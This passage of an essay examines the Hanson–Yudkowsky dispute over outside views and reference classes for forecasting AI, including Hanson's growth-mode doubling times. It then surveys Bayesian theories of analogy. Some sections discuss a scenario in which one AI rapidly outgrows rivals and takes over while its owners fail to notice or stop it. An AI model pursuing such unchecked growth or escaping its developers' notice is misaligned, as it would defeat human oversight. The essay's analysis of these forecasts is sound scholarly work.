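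The forecast's precision depends on which of the two models one uses, a judgement about how best to describe past growth that is made before AI is considered. Plain addition fits the data almost as well as the other model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and has the same number of adjustable parameters. But it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. It also gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. The past speed-ups then range from about 4 times to about 270 times, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

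Hanson checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold in that century. The plain-addition model predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

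By 1900 industrial growth was well under way, so this check tests whether the models could follow a transition that had already begun, which is easier than foreseeing one. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known the first two speed-ups in the table. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each speed-up gives a next doubling time of about 4 or 6 years. Hanson's fitted value is 6.3 years, and the observed value is about 15. That is very good for a forecast about an unknown era, but it is a single success, and the forecaster would have needed estimates that Hanson made with hindsight.

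Hanson presented the argument to a wider public in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If the number is similar each time, "for some as yet unknown reason", the next transition is already overdue. He also wrote that another speed-up of between 60 and 250 times would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, but those figures give three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years would give roughly the range he printed.

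By 2023 Hanson was more cautious. He expected the transition sometime in the next few centuries and thought it would lead to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. He expected it to take roughly a decade, whereas in 2008 he had expected a few years at most.

The magazine article also contains a causal argument. Improving one small sector can't speed up a whole economy much, because of diminishing returns. But human labour earns about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most of it would affect nearly everything. Hanson thought the most likely machines of this kind were computer copies of human brains. Firms could make these workers faster than parents can raise and educate children, and that alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing was also falling faster than the economy was growing, and heavier use of computers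 would bring further improvements.

This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but not a doubling time of two weeks. A reader of Hanson's later post *Testing My Growth Model* quoted an earlier calculation of his in which machine intelligence makes the economy double every 18 months, which is about forty times slower. The figure in weeks therefore comes from the comparison with past eras, and that comparison requires some reason to think the size of the speed-up will repeat. Hanson's growth paper suggests that a new mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This might explain when a transition happens, but not why each new mode should be roughly 150 or 250 times as fast as the last. In Hesse's terms, Hanson had horizontal similarities between the eras but no vertical relation to explain the size of the speed-up, which he carried over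 to the next era.

### Why a single AI should not take over

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post of 20 June 2008, Hanson also concluded that those who start a new growth mode gain an advantage, but a smaller one each time. He used "singularity" for any sudden switch to a faster growth mode. He was answering some people's fear that an AI in somebody's basement might grow powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. He suggested three reasons why the advantage shrinks.

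One reason is that fewer generations now fit into a doubling. If a human generation lasts 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy about 36, and today's economy takes less than one. If rivals catch up within a fixed fraction of a doubling time, an innovator's descendants have had fewer and fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. Hanson admitted that this reason depends on the length of a generation. Software can be copied in minutes, so the trend might reverse for AI.

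It also matters whether rivals catch up faster when growth is faster. Suppose rivals need six months to copy an innovation, whatever the growth rate, and only the innovator grows in the meantime. With a doubling time of 15 years, the innovator grows about 2%. With a doubling time of two weeks, it doubles 13 times and ends up about 8,000 times larger. So Hanson's first forecast makes his second harder to defend unless copying speeds up too.

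His other reasons concern contact between groups. When groups can't share information, a new insight spreads mainly because the people who have it displace those who don't, but when groups can share it, latecomers survive by learning. Groups that depend on one another also find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality.

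Hanson considered the trends behind these two reasons robust. But these trends protect people who share in the new knowledge or have something the innovator needs, and the case of Western Europe shows that others can do much worse. One reader pointed out that rivals could see how a farm or a factory worked and copy it, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on a private server. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI project would depend on the rest of the world, and we can't infer from past transitions how self-sufficient a new kind of machine would be.

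### The quarrel over reference classes

Hanson called this an outside view. He and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2005 about whether an outside view of AI was possible. Hanson opened a mailing-list thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), by quoting a book review that described the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo. They held that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when both are applied with equal skill. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations have taken.

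Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that is nearly "independent and identically distributed", like flips of the same coin, where no flip affects another and the chance of heads stays the same. He thought the outside view had worked for a team writing a school curriculum because everyone could see that the right comparison was with other curriculum projects.

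Hanson denied that the method needs data like this. To show this, he proposed a reference class of all the occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. We could count how often the event occurred and how long it took. He said this would give a useful estimate even if we knew nothing else about AI.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea what such a count would show when he proposed it. He asked why the count should not instead cover predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of the relevant cases, so whoever made one would tend to remember the successes or failures that supported the conclusion they favoured. For Yudkowsky, a forecaster has an outside view when they can learn from a paper or an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

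Hanson replied the same day that people can do statistics on any set of cases. They choose a class of models, assign prior probabilities and "turn the Bayes rule crank". He conceded that dropping cases because of the direction they push the result may bias it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important problems as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

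To forecast the next doubling time from Hanson's growth model, we can measure each of the three speed-ups in the table by how many times the doubling time halved, and treat these measurements as draws from one bell curve. With a standard prior that favours no particular centre or spread, Bayes' theorem gives a 95% range of about half a week to seven weeks, which is surprisingly informative for three cases. But the same calculation with the four speed-ups from plain addition gives a range from about three hours to nearly five centuries. Hanson was right that the method can be applied to any dataset, but the result depends on choices that the data barely constrain, as Yudkowsky feared.

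Yudkowsky's own condition was too strict. The two hundred hatchbacks in the earlier example had different drivers and roads, but their record was still useful. Statisticians often need only exchangeability, a weaker condition that belongs with the Bayesian accounts of analogy. A reference class can also be informative without being obvious, but then the forecaster has to defend it. Yudkowsky refused to list what makes a class obvious, which left little to argue from except intuition.

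The dispute resumed in June 2008, right after Hanson's post about the basement AI, when Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. It is based on an argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so since death comes from life, life must come from death, and our souls must therefore exist in the underworld. An invented character called Phaecrinon objects that sleep and death are different. Plato answers that Phaecrinon is taking the inside view, as software managers do when they insist that their own projects are special.

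Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cycles such as sleep or the rising and setting of the sun. Phaecrinon says that if two people find different reference classes self-evident, they have no way to settle the matter. If they argue about how the thing works inside, they are at least arguing about the same subject, and somebody may eventually test their claims.

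Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. When Phaecrinon mentions engineers who calculate how a new bridge will behave, Plato answers that they have a record of success with such calculations, so the outside view itself supports trusting them. He also says that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. Someone who has only watched humans sleep might reasonably guess, without much confidence, that a cat sleeps for about as long. The dialogue ends with Plato pointing out that two people who discuss internal causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and Phaecrinon doesn't reply. Arguing in the same terms makes a dispute easier to resolve, but both sides can still agree on a wrong answer.

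Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had not claimed his outside view was the only one or the best, or that it overruled every inside view. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable. He agreed that when people know less, they disagree more about which cases to include and how to describe them, which makes an outside view less useful. But he argued that ignorance harms inside views in the same way, because a modeller has to pick a few factors to represent and a spread of possible values for each, and those choices are more open to dispute when people know less. He therefore saw no general rule that inside views gain in relative value as uncertainty grows.

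This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that discrediting the reference class establishes the inside view. Yudkowsky did not quite claim that, since Phaecrinon defends only what Yudkowsky later called the weak inside view. The two men disagreed less than the tone of their posts suggests, mainly about whether comparison with farming and industry was weak evidence or no evidence. Hanson also asked for a clear inside analysis of how unequal the next transition would be, one that others could review. So far he had only seen people say that nobody could rule out huge inequality. The June dialogue contains no such analysis, and Yudkowsky's most detailed attempt, a paper on self-improving AI, came five years later, in 2013.

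### Abstractions and where they come from

In November, Hanson moved the argument from similar cases to useful descriptions. Most of *Abstraction, Not Analogy* is about how to describe a hammer for different purposes. Each purpose needs its own description, which leaves out nearly everything that matters for the others. We need the hammer's length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in the recoil to work out how hard it hits. We need to know that it is long and conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. We need its price and the number sold to understand its place in the economy.

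Hanson used this to attack Yudkowsky's contrast between surface and depth. Suppose a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colouring. This similarity is superficial to someone who wants to know how hard the hammer will be to carry around, but as deep as any to someone choosing decorations for a wall. So we can't call a feature deep or superficial until we know the question.

He is right about this. The silver paint on the driver's hatchback affects its resale value but not its clutch. Still, the point doesn't favour either man's forecast. Once the question is fixed, some features bear on the answer and others don't, so Yudkowsky could restate his whole complaint by saying that a past speed-up in economic growth doesn't bear on what a self-improving AI will do.

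Hanson claimed that economists who study innovation and growth have suitable abstractions, and that in those terms the arrival of humans, farming and industry is relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of "optimization", the power of a process to bring about unlikely results. Hanson thought they should compare how well each set of abstractions suited the problem.

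In *Whence Your Abstractions?* Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction is never neutral, because grouping things together implies that they should be treated alike when making predictions. He wrote that someone who applies the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has very nearly finished their argument. He wanted to know what justified grouping them together.

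Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's hammer example, in which the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. He pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very awkward to pack. People agree at once because they picture trying to fit the pin into the tool kit. He argued that people use such causal pictures to choose their abstractions and then forget that they did. He added that all of Hanson's examples assess the hammer directly, and none of them predicts what a hammer will do from the behaviour of something else.

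The hemlock example was meant to distinguish class boundaries based on similarity from those based on causes. An observer who has watched others drink the poison and a biochemist who knows how it works both expect Socrates to die. If Socrates had an unusual mutation, the observer could only wonder whether he still belonged to the class, but the biochemist could work out whether the poison would still act on him. The difficulty with AI is knowing which differences matter, so this is an advantage for the causal method.

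The biochemist relies on past cases too, though. Yudkowsky's biochemist says they have never seen the poison at work, but have seen many organic molecules and know how those behave. Plato makes the same point about engineers, who assume that screws will behave as they always have. In both examples, the causal reasoner uses plentiful records about parts to work out what happens when the parts are combined. In 2008 nobody had comparable records for the parts of a self-improving AI, so Yudkowsky's preferred method had no such cases to draw on.

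Hanson replied in the comments that his list of events was not arbitrary. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario was itself a sudden speed-up in growth, in a system whose capacity depends mostly on its knowledge, and that economists had abstractions for such systems. Thousands of researchers, he said, had tested those abstractions over decades by trying to apply them. Another commenter noted that if Hanson's term "singularity" was very broad, Yudkowsky's "optimization process" was too.

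Hanson returned to this in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, where he said his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they relied on untested abstractions. People can test an abstraction by applying it to known examples, looking for patterns it should fit, and comparing its results with those of related ideas. He thought academics did this more strictly than the informal communities he otherwise enjoyed. One reader replied that respected scholars had endorsed false medicine for centuries, and that only experiments and proofs had stopped this.

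Hanson's own forecast does not easily meet this standard. Economists had tested the idea of exponential growth, and several had modelled the Industrial Revolution as a switch from slow to fast growth. But Hanson says in his growth paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled long-term history as a sequence of exponential modes. His forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on that sequence and on the assumption that its ratios will repeat. So he was combining familiar parts in a way his profession had not tested, which is roughly what he accused Yudkowsky of doing.

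Hanson tried to test his model in *Testing My Growth Model*. He pointed out that, if the model was right, growth should have sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists placed 50,000 years ago. He then cited new finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembled much later ones. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they are little evidence about the ratio between one growth mode and the next, which the forecast uses. Hanson also conceded that the data on the early eras is poor.

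### Reference class tennis

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called the dispute "reference class tennis", and the name stuck. A contributor to the website *Less Wrong* had put belief in a coming intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, which had supposedly been wrong every time. Hanson had put AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose a class, he would put AI with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking far too cautious. The three classes give different forecasts, and whichever one comes true, its supporters can say afterwards that AI was always similar to their examples.

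Yudkowsky suggested setting the labels aside and listing the facts. For a student who is late with homework, the list might include dozens of assignments that students planned to finish ten days early but finished one day before the deadline. The implication for the next assignment is obvious. For AI, the list consists of Hanson's doubling times for animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation from this list interesting but didn't believe it. He objected more strongly to Hanson's suggestion that anyone who adjusted the estimate in light of other arguments was probably just showing off inside knowledge.

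Hanson thought this unfair, since he had kept engaging with those other arguments long after his June 2008 post. He now described inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Towards the outside end, people use abstractions whose value is widely known, and reason in short steps. Towards the inside end, they use more specialised abstractions and longer chains of inference. He proposed that each side state its abstractions openly, admit what they leave out, and look at how well they had worked for other people. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with it when Hanson put it that way.

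Neither man carried out the programme in that exchange. Hanson asked for the track record of "intelligence" and "self-improving" as tools of prediction, and Yudkowsky didn't supply one. Yudkowsky asked how anyone should proceed once Hanson had said that his own abstractions lay closer to the surface and his reference class was therefore better. Hanson proposed what people should discuss, but gave no way to choose between a well-tested abstraction that may not fit the case and an untested one that might.

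### Shapira's question

Liron Shapira, who places himself in Yudkowsky's camp on AI risk, acknowledged in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that Hanson's table showed a trend, but asked what rule of inference allowed anyone to extend it to AI.

He illustrated this with the question of whether a 100-megaton nuclear explosion over New York would cause human extinction. To answer it, someone would calculate the energy released and how the destruction of a region 300 miles wide would affect everyone else. It would be absurd to answer that transitions between economic eras have always taken longer than a few minutes. But according to Shapira, we know it is absurd only because we have already thought about what bombs do. The causal reasoning determines our answer, and we then say the trend didn't apply if it is far from that answer, or cite it as support if the two agree.

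Shapira is right that we need some causal knowledge to know when a comparison applies, but it doesn't follow that the comparison adds nothing. In the clutch example, a driver who knows that the type of road matters knows which cars to look up, but not what share of them need a new clutch. He gets that figure by counting, and might be unable to calculate it even if he understood clutches quite well. So we can use causal knowledge to choose a reference class, then get a number from the class that we couldn't get from causal knowledge. This is harder to do for AI because Hanson's class has three or four members, and people who understand the subject disagree about whether AI belongs in it.

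Hanson had used another reference class in the 2023 post that Shapira was answering. He noted that bursts of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and that those who feared an imminent takeover of all human work had been wrong each time. Shapira didn't count this as evidence, because he expects trouble only once AI passes a threshold near human ability, and no earlier machine had come close to it. His reply applies Yudkowsky's rule about shifts in underlying causes. But if nothing below the threshold counts as evidence, no run of false alarms can lower Shapira's confidence before AI reaches it.

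In the comments, Hanson complained that Shapira called his estimates arbitrary but offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". He thought appealing to uncertainty was not enough, because the disaster scenario needs several unlikely assumptions besides speed, such as that one AI suddenly outgrows all the others and that its owners fail to notice or stop it. He added that Shapira could not explain the owners' failure by the AI's superior intelligence, since the AI would acquire that only after the growth they had failed to notice. Another commenter answered that no superior intelligence was necessary, because developers lacked good measures of dangerous abilities and had no mechanism to halt training automatically when a system reached some limit.

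Shapira himself answered that there must be fairly simple designs for machines that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and he asked why the path from today's systems to the first of these should be long. But Hanson had asked how fast AI would develop, and the existence of such designs would show only where that development could end up. The path could be short or long, and Shapira gave no way of estimating the odds beyond saying that he saw no reason to be more than 90% sure of a survivable pace.

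Hanson didn't answer Shapira's question either. He never stated a rule under which economic eras are evidence about AI but not about bombs. The best candidate is in his 2008 article, where he argued that machines able to replace most human labour would speed up the whole economy, as farming and industry did. This causal argument gives a reason to put AI in the same class, but it doesn't show that the ratio will repeat. The lack of a rival estimate doesn't make his own more accurate either. A forecaster without a good basis for a rate can give a very wide range, such as the three hours to five centuries that his simpler model supports.

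## Bayesian accounts of analogy

Hanson thought people could apply Bayes' theorem to any set of cases. To apply it to an analogy, one usually adds a hypothesis that the source and target share a mechanism, then asks how strongly their known similarities support it.

### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A vet on an island finds goats with fever, pale gums and swollen glands. On the mainland, a blood parasite gives sheep an illness with the same signs, and a cheap drug cures them. The vet wants to know whether the first goat she treats with the drug will recover. In her analogy, the sheep illness is the source and the goat illness is the target.

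Leaving the three signs aside, she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the same parasite is at work. With the parasite, the goats would show these signs with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. A treated goat has a 0.95 chance of recovering if it has the parasite and a 0.1 chance if it has something else. So:

P(parasite given the signs) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

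P(recovery) = 0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.46

Without the signs, her answer would have been 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.27. The similarity to the sheep illness raised it by 0.19.

A colleague accepts all these figures except the prior, which he sets at 0.02 because he thinks the parasite hardly ever infects goats. Suppose instead that the vet never examined the goats and heard about the signs from a salesman for the drug, who went through a list of fifty signs and mentioned only three that matched. The salesman could have found three matches between almost any two illnesses, so his report is equally likely with or without the parasite and is not evidence either way.

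| | Prior for a shared parasite | After the signs | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vet | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Her sceptical colleague | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The vet, relying on the salesman | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

Yudkowsky had both kinds of doubt about Hanson's reference classes. He gave them a low prior, and he suspected that people pick the cases that suit them, as the salesman did.

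The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the salesman's trick the problem of bias, and raises it against an older way of assigning probabilities to analogies. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other. In 1956 Roy Harrod compared the known properties to balls drawn at random from an urn. But nobody picks properties at random, and it is unclear how to count them, since "fever" could be one property or several. The vet avoids the counting problem by giving the whole set of signs one probability under each hypothesis, but she still needs to know how the signs came to her attention.

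### Galileo's mountains

The vet's answer depends on her numbers, but Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, give general conditions under which a similarity raises the probability of a conclusion. Their example is Galileo's 1610 argument that the Moon has mountains. He saw that the line between its bright and dark parts was wavy, much like the edge of sunlight on Earth when the sun rises over mountains and valleys.

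Nappo and Cangiotti connect the likeness to the conclusion with a "bridge" hypothesis, that the Earth and the Moon are the same kind of body, with similarly irregular surfaces. Leaving aside cases where something is already certain, they require that:

- the matching lines are more likely if the bridge hypothesis is true than if it is false;
- mountains on the Moon are more likely if the bridge hypothesis is true;
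- once we know whether the bridge hypothesis is true, the matching lines don't count against mountains.

If these conditions hold, the matching lines must make mountains more probable. They raise the probability of the bridge hypothesis, which raises the probability of mountains, and they don't lower it in any other way. The vet's calculation has the same form, with the shared parasite as the bridge.

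This shows the direction of the change but not its size. Nappo and Cangiotti say the matching lines need to be only slightly more likely under the bridge hypothesis, so an analogy could satisfy every condition and still provide almost no support for its conclusion.

The conditions do exclude some bad analogies that Mill's rule would allow. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. A Bayesian can explain this by assigning zero probability to a mechanism that swans and lines share, but that only records our earlier judgement about relevance.

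### Exchangeability

The vet had one source, but people often have a series of past cases. Cases are exchangeable for a person if the probability they give a sequence of results doesn't depend on its order. Someone who treats the goats as exchangeable, for example, gives "recovers, recovers, dies" the same probability as "dies, recovers, recovers".

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for an endless series of yes-or-no cases, this judgement is equivalent to treating them as flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The probability of any particular sequence with h successes in n cases is

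∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n − h) dμ(p)

where p is a possible bias and μ is the person's prior over all the possible biases. In other words, she works out how probable the sequence is for each bias and takes a weighted average.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, ten heads in a row shouldn't change her forecast for the next flip, because the flips are independent. But the two hatchbacks were not independent, since the failure of one clutch raised the probability that the other would fail. In 2005 Yudkowsky asked for data that was nearly "independent and identically distributed". Taken literally, this would mean data like flips of a coin with a known bias, from which there is nothing to learn. If he had in mind flips of a coin whose bias nobody knows, he was describing exchangeability.

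De Finetti also studied a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, which doesn't require every case to have the same probability. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, illustrates it with two coins that someone judges to be similar but not indistinguishable. Reordering the flips of either coin doesn't change her probabilities, but swapping a flip of one with a flip of the other may change them. Her prior can still link the coins' biases, so that heads on the first coin make her expect more heads on the second. De Finetti considered this a type of analogical inference. The link matters less as she flips the second coin more, because her predictions about it come to depend almost entirely on its own results.

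De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement that depends on knowing something about the situation. Someone who makes this judgement and rejects the forecasts that follow is inconsistent, but no one has to make it. In *The Outside View’s Domain*, Phaecrinon in effect refuses to make it when he tells Plato that calling several things "cyclical processes" doesn't turn them into random samples from "a great Barrel of Cyclical Processes".

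Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time treats the coming speed-up as exchangeable with three earlier ones. He and Yudkowsky could have compromised on partial exchangeability, which would treat past transitions and AI as flips of two different but related coins. But with three flips of the first coin and none of the second, the forecast would depend almost entirely on how strongly the prior linked the two, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

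### Carnap's inductive logic

From the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for rules that would determine the probability of the next observation from earlier ones. In his mature system,

P(next outcome is i) = (nᵢ + αᵢ) ÷ (n + sum of all the α's)

Here n is the number of observations so far, nᵢ is the number that had outcome i, and the α's are starting weights. The rule is a sensible way to learn from repetition, but it handles analogy badly. Suppose a wheel of fortune has twelve segments, each with a starting weight of 1, and the first spin stops at segment 3. The probability of segment 3 rises from 1/12 to 2/13. Every other segment drops to 1/13, whether it is next to segment 3, like segment 4, or on the far side, like segment 9. Anyone who suspects that the wheel is lopsided should give segment 4 a probability higher than 1/13. The rule can't allow for this because the forecast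 for an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of spins.

In 1993 Brian Skyrms suggested mixing several Carnapian rules. Suppose a wheel with four segments is weighted either towards segments 1 and 2 or towards 3 and 4, with equal probability. One rule could have starting weights of 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the other 1, 1, 4 and 4. Each segment then starts with a probability of 0.25. If the first spin stops at segment 1, the rule that favours segments 1 and 2 becomes four times as probable as the other. The probability of segment 2 rises to 0.31, while those of segments 3 and 4 each fall to 0.15. The mixture gets this right because it contains a hypothesis for each way the wheel might be weighted. Skyrms kept exchangeability, so the influence of neighbouring segments fades as the spins accumulate.

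Others, including Ilkka Niiniluoto and Theo Kuipers, gave up exchangeability and let similar outcomes count permanently. Huttegger complains that it is unclear what assumptions would justify their formulas. He derives a formula of his own from explicit axioms, one of which is a weakened form of partial exchangeability. For the goats it would be

P(next goat has outcome i) = (goats with i + β × sheep with i + αᵢ) ÷ (all goats + β × all sheep + sum of all the α's)

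where β is how much a sheep counts compared with a goat. Suppose the vet hasn't treated any goats yet, but has records of 40 treated sheep, of which 30 recovered and the rest either died or stayed ill. With a starting weight of 1 for each of the three outcomes and a β of 0.25, the first goat has a 65% chance of recovering. If β is 0, the chance is 33%, and if β is 1, it is 72%.

In this formula β never shrinks. Suppose the vet keeps treating equal numbers of sheep and goats, and 75% of the sheep recover but only 25% of the goats. With a β of 0.25, her forecast for goats settles at 35% rather than 25%, which seems wrong in this case. Huttegger defends permanent influence only where the two types of case depend on each other in a lasting way. He concludes that different situations call for different logics, which still leaves someone to decide which situation they are in.

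Other attempts at a general rule have had trouble too. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes assumed that the variety in the universe is limited, and showed that known similarities between two things then raise the probability of a further similarity. Hesse pointed out that this result fails if there is also a significant known difference. Paul Bartha (2015) recounts in *Analogy in the natural sciences* that she was openly sceptical in her book about extending Carnap's logic to analogy, but more hopeful in a 1964 paper about one of his later systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work in Carnap's tradition mostly concerns a simpler kind of similarity than that found in arguments such as Priestley's.

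### Generalizing from examples

In 2001 the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths published a Bayesian theory of how people extend a property from known examples to new ones. The learner considers hypotheses about which things have the property. The probability that a new thing has it is the total probability of the hypotheses that include that thing.

For example, suppose an infection affects either four breeds of sheep or those four and four breeds of goat, and the two hypotheses are equally probable. Sick animals turn up at random from all the breeds that can catch it. Any given breed of sheep then has a 1/4 chance of turning up first if only sheep are vulnerable, and a 1/8 chance if goats are too. After one sick sheep, the probability that goats can catch the infection falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After three sick sheep, it is 1/9, because the more sick animals turn up,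 the less likely it is that all of them would be sheep if goats were also vulnerable.

This depends on how the examples were selected. If the vet had tested only sheep, the results would not distinguish between the hypotheses, and the probability for goats would stay at 1/2. Similarly, all of Hanson's economic transitions involved humans or their ancestors, but this is little evidence that machines can't cause one, because until recently no machines existed that might have done so.

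In this theory, similarity is a result of the calculation. Two things are similar to the extent that the same plausible hypotheses include both. *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems*, which Griffiths also co-authored, presents a model that averages the predictions from many familiar systems, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Both theories explain how a learner should use hypotheses and their priors, but someone has to provide those hypotheses and priors.

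### One shared property

One possible source of the priors is Ockham's razor, which a commenter used in June 2008 to argue from one shared property to another. Comparing the simplicity of descriptions of a single thing gives this argument little support, but comparing the simplicity of general laws gives it more.

Suppose X and Y both have property A, and we want to know whether Y also has property B. There are three possibilities: everything with A has B, nothing with A has B, or half of the things with A have B, in no particular pattern. The two simple laws each have a probability of 0.1, and the patternless case has a probability of 0.8. Before we look at X, the probability that Y has B is 0.5. We then find that X has B, which rules out the law that nothing with A has B. The probability that everything with A has B rises to 0.2, and the probability that Y has B rises to 0.6.

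So the commenter was right that one shared property can be evidence for another. The strength of that evidence depends on the prior probability we give the simple laws. If we give them 0.01 each, the chance rises only to 0.51. The commenter argued that we have to prefer simple hypotheses on average, because there is no limit to how complicated hypotheses can get and their probabilities must add up to 1. But this argument doesn't determine whether a particular law should get 0.1 or 0.01.

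We also can't use simplicity to work out which shared property matters, since "silver cars have weak clutches" is no more complicated than "cars of this model have weak clutches".

### Bartha's objections

Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, doubts that an analogy can confirm a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if adding it to our background knowledge makes the hypothesis more probable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he makes three objections:

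1. It is not clear that we can put everything an analogy tells us into a single statement of evidence.
2. Even if we can, we usually knew it already, so adding it to our background knowledge changes nothing.
3. People often use analogies to support new hypotheses, which may not have a prior probability to raise.

The vet can answer the objection about a single statement. Her evidence is that the goats have three particular signs, and her knowledge of sheep is background. The objection would be harder to answer for a rambling historical comparison, where people disagree about what the similarities are.

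The objection about old knowledge is more serious. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These facts were already known. The vet could have the same problem. If she had chosen her prior of 0.2 after examining the goats, it would already take the signs into account. The right answer would then be 0.27, and calculating 0.46 would count the signs twice. She also cannot adopt a rule that raises her confidence whenever she thinks of an analogy. Bartha cites an argument by Bas van Fraassen that anyone who follows such a rule without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is bound to lose money.

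But some similarities are newly discovered. Schaumann didn't know that meperidine would curl the tails of mice until he tried it, and Nappo and Cangiotti restrict their account to cases like this. When a similarity is already known, a Bayesian can try to imagine what she would have believed without knowing it, and update from there. The vet can do this by asking how often parasites pass from sheep to goats, but it is much harder to say how likely life on Mars would seem to someone who didn't know that Mars orbits the sun.

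Bartha suggests that analogies might help us choose priors. An analogy could show that a new hypothesis deserves a prior high enough for later evidence to make a difference, and he thinks even an orthodox Bayesian like de Finetti might accept this. He also mentions Bayesians who let people revise their priors without following any rule, as archaeologists in effect do when they reinterpret old finds.

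In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha supports the idea about priors with an argument from symmetry. Kenny Easwaran, who reviewed the book, considers this its most significant argument. Someone shopping for a used car is still considering one of those on the lot. If another car shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, doesn't differ in any of the others, it would be unreasonable to rule it out. In the same way, if a hypothesis is plausible in one field, its counterpart in a relevantly similar field should get a prior that isn't negligible. This answers the objection about new hypotheses, but only by making analogy a source of priors. It also does very little to settle how large the prior should be.

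The encyclopedia also discusses experiments that use an analogy to collect new evidence. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off heat radiation, but this radiation would be too faint to detect against the background radiation of the universe. In 1981 William Unruh noticed that sound waves in a fluid that accelerates past the speed of sound obey equations of the same form as those for waves near a black hole. Sound can't travel back upstream from the fast-moving region, just as light can't leave a black hole. Physicists have created these flows, called "dumb holes", in the laboratory and looked for the equivalent radiation.

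In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) link the fluid to the black hole by assuming that the effect doesn't depend on the fine details of the medium. They prove that, given certain priors, finding the radiation in the fluid makes it more probable in black holes. They also show that we learn less about black holes from the experiments when we are already confident about the physics of the medium. Each new type of dumb hole eventually adds less support than the one before, and even a very large variety would not settle whether black holes radiate. The vet faces a similar limit, because no number of shared signs could raise her forecast above 0.95.

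In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich object that this is circular, because it assumes that Hawking's theoretical framework applies to black holes in the first place. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves on the Moon as it does on Earth, yet the wavy line was some evidence for mountains. An inductive argument can rely on an assumption that is merely probable. They also think Dardashti and colleagues are too generous in giving the assumption about fine details a prior above one half. The theorem that Dardashti's group relies on holds only under conditions nobody has verified for black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti accept that a calculation of this kind can show confirmation, but they start with a lower prior and so expect a much smaller effect.

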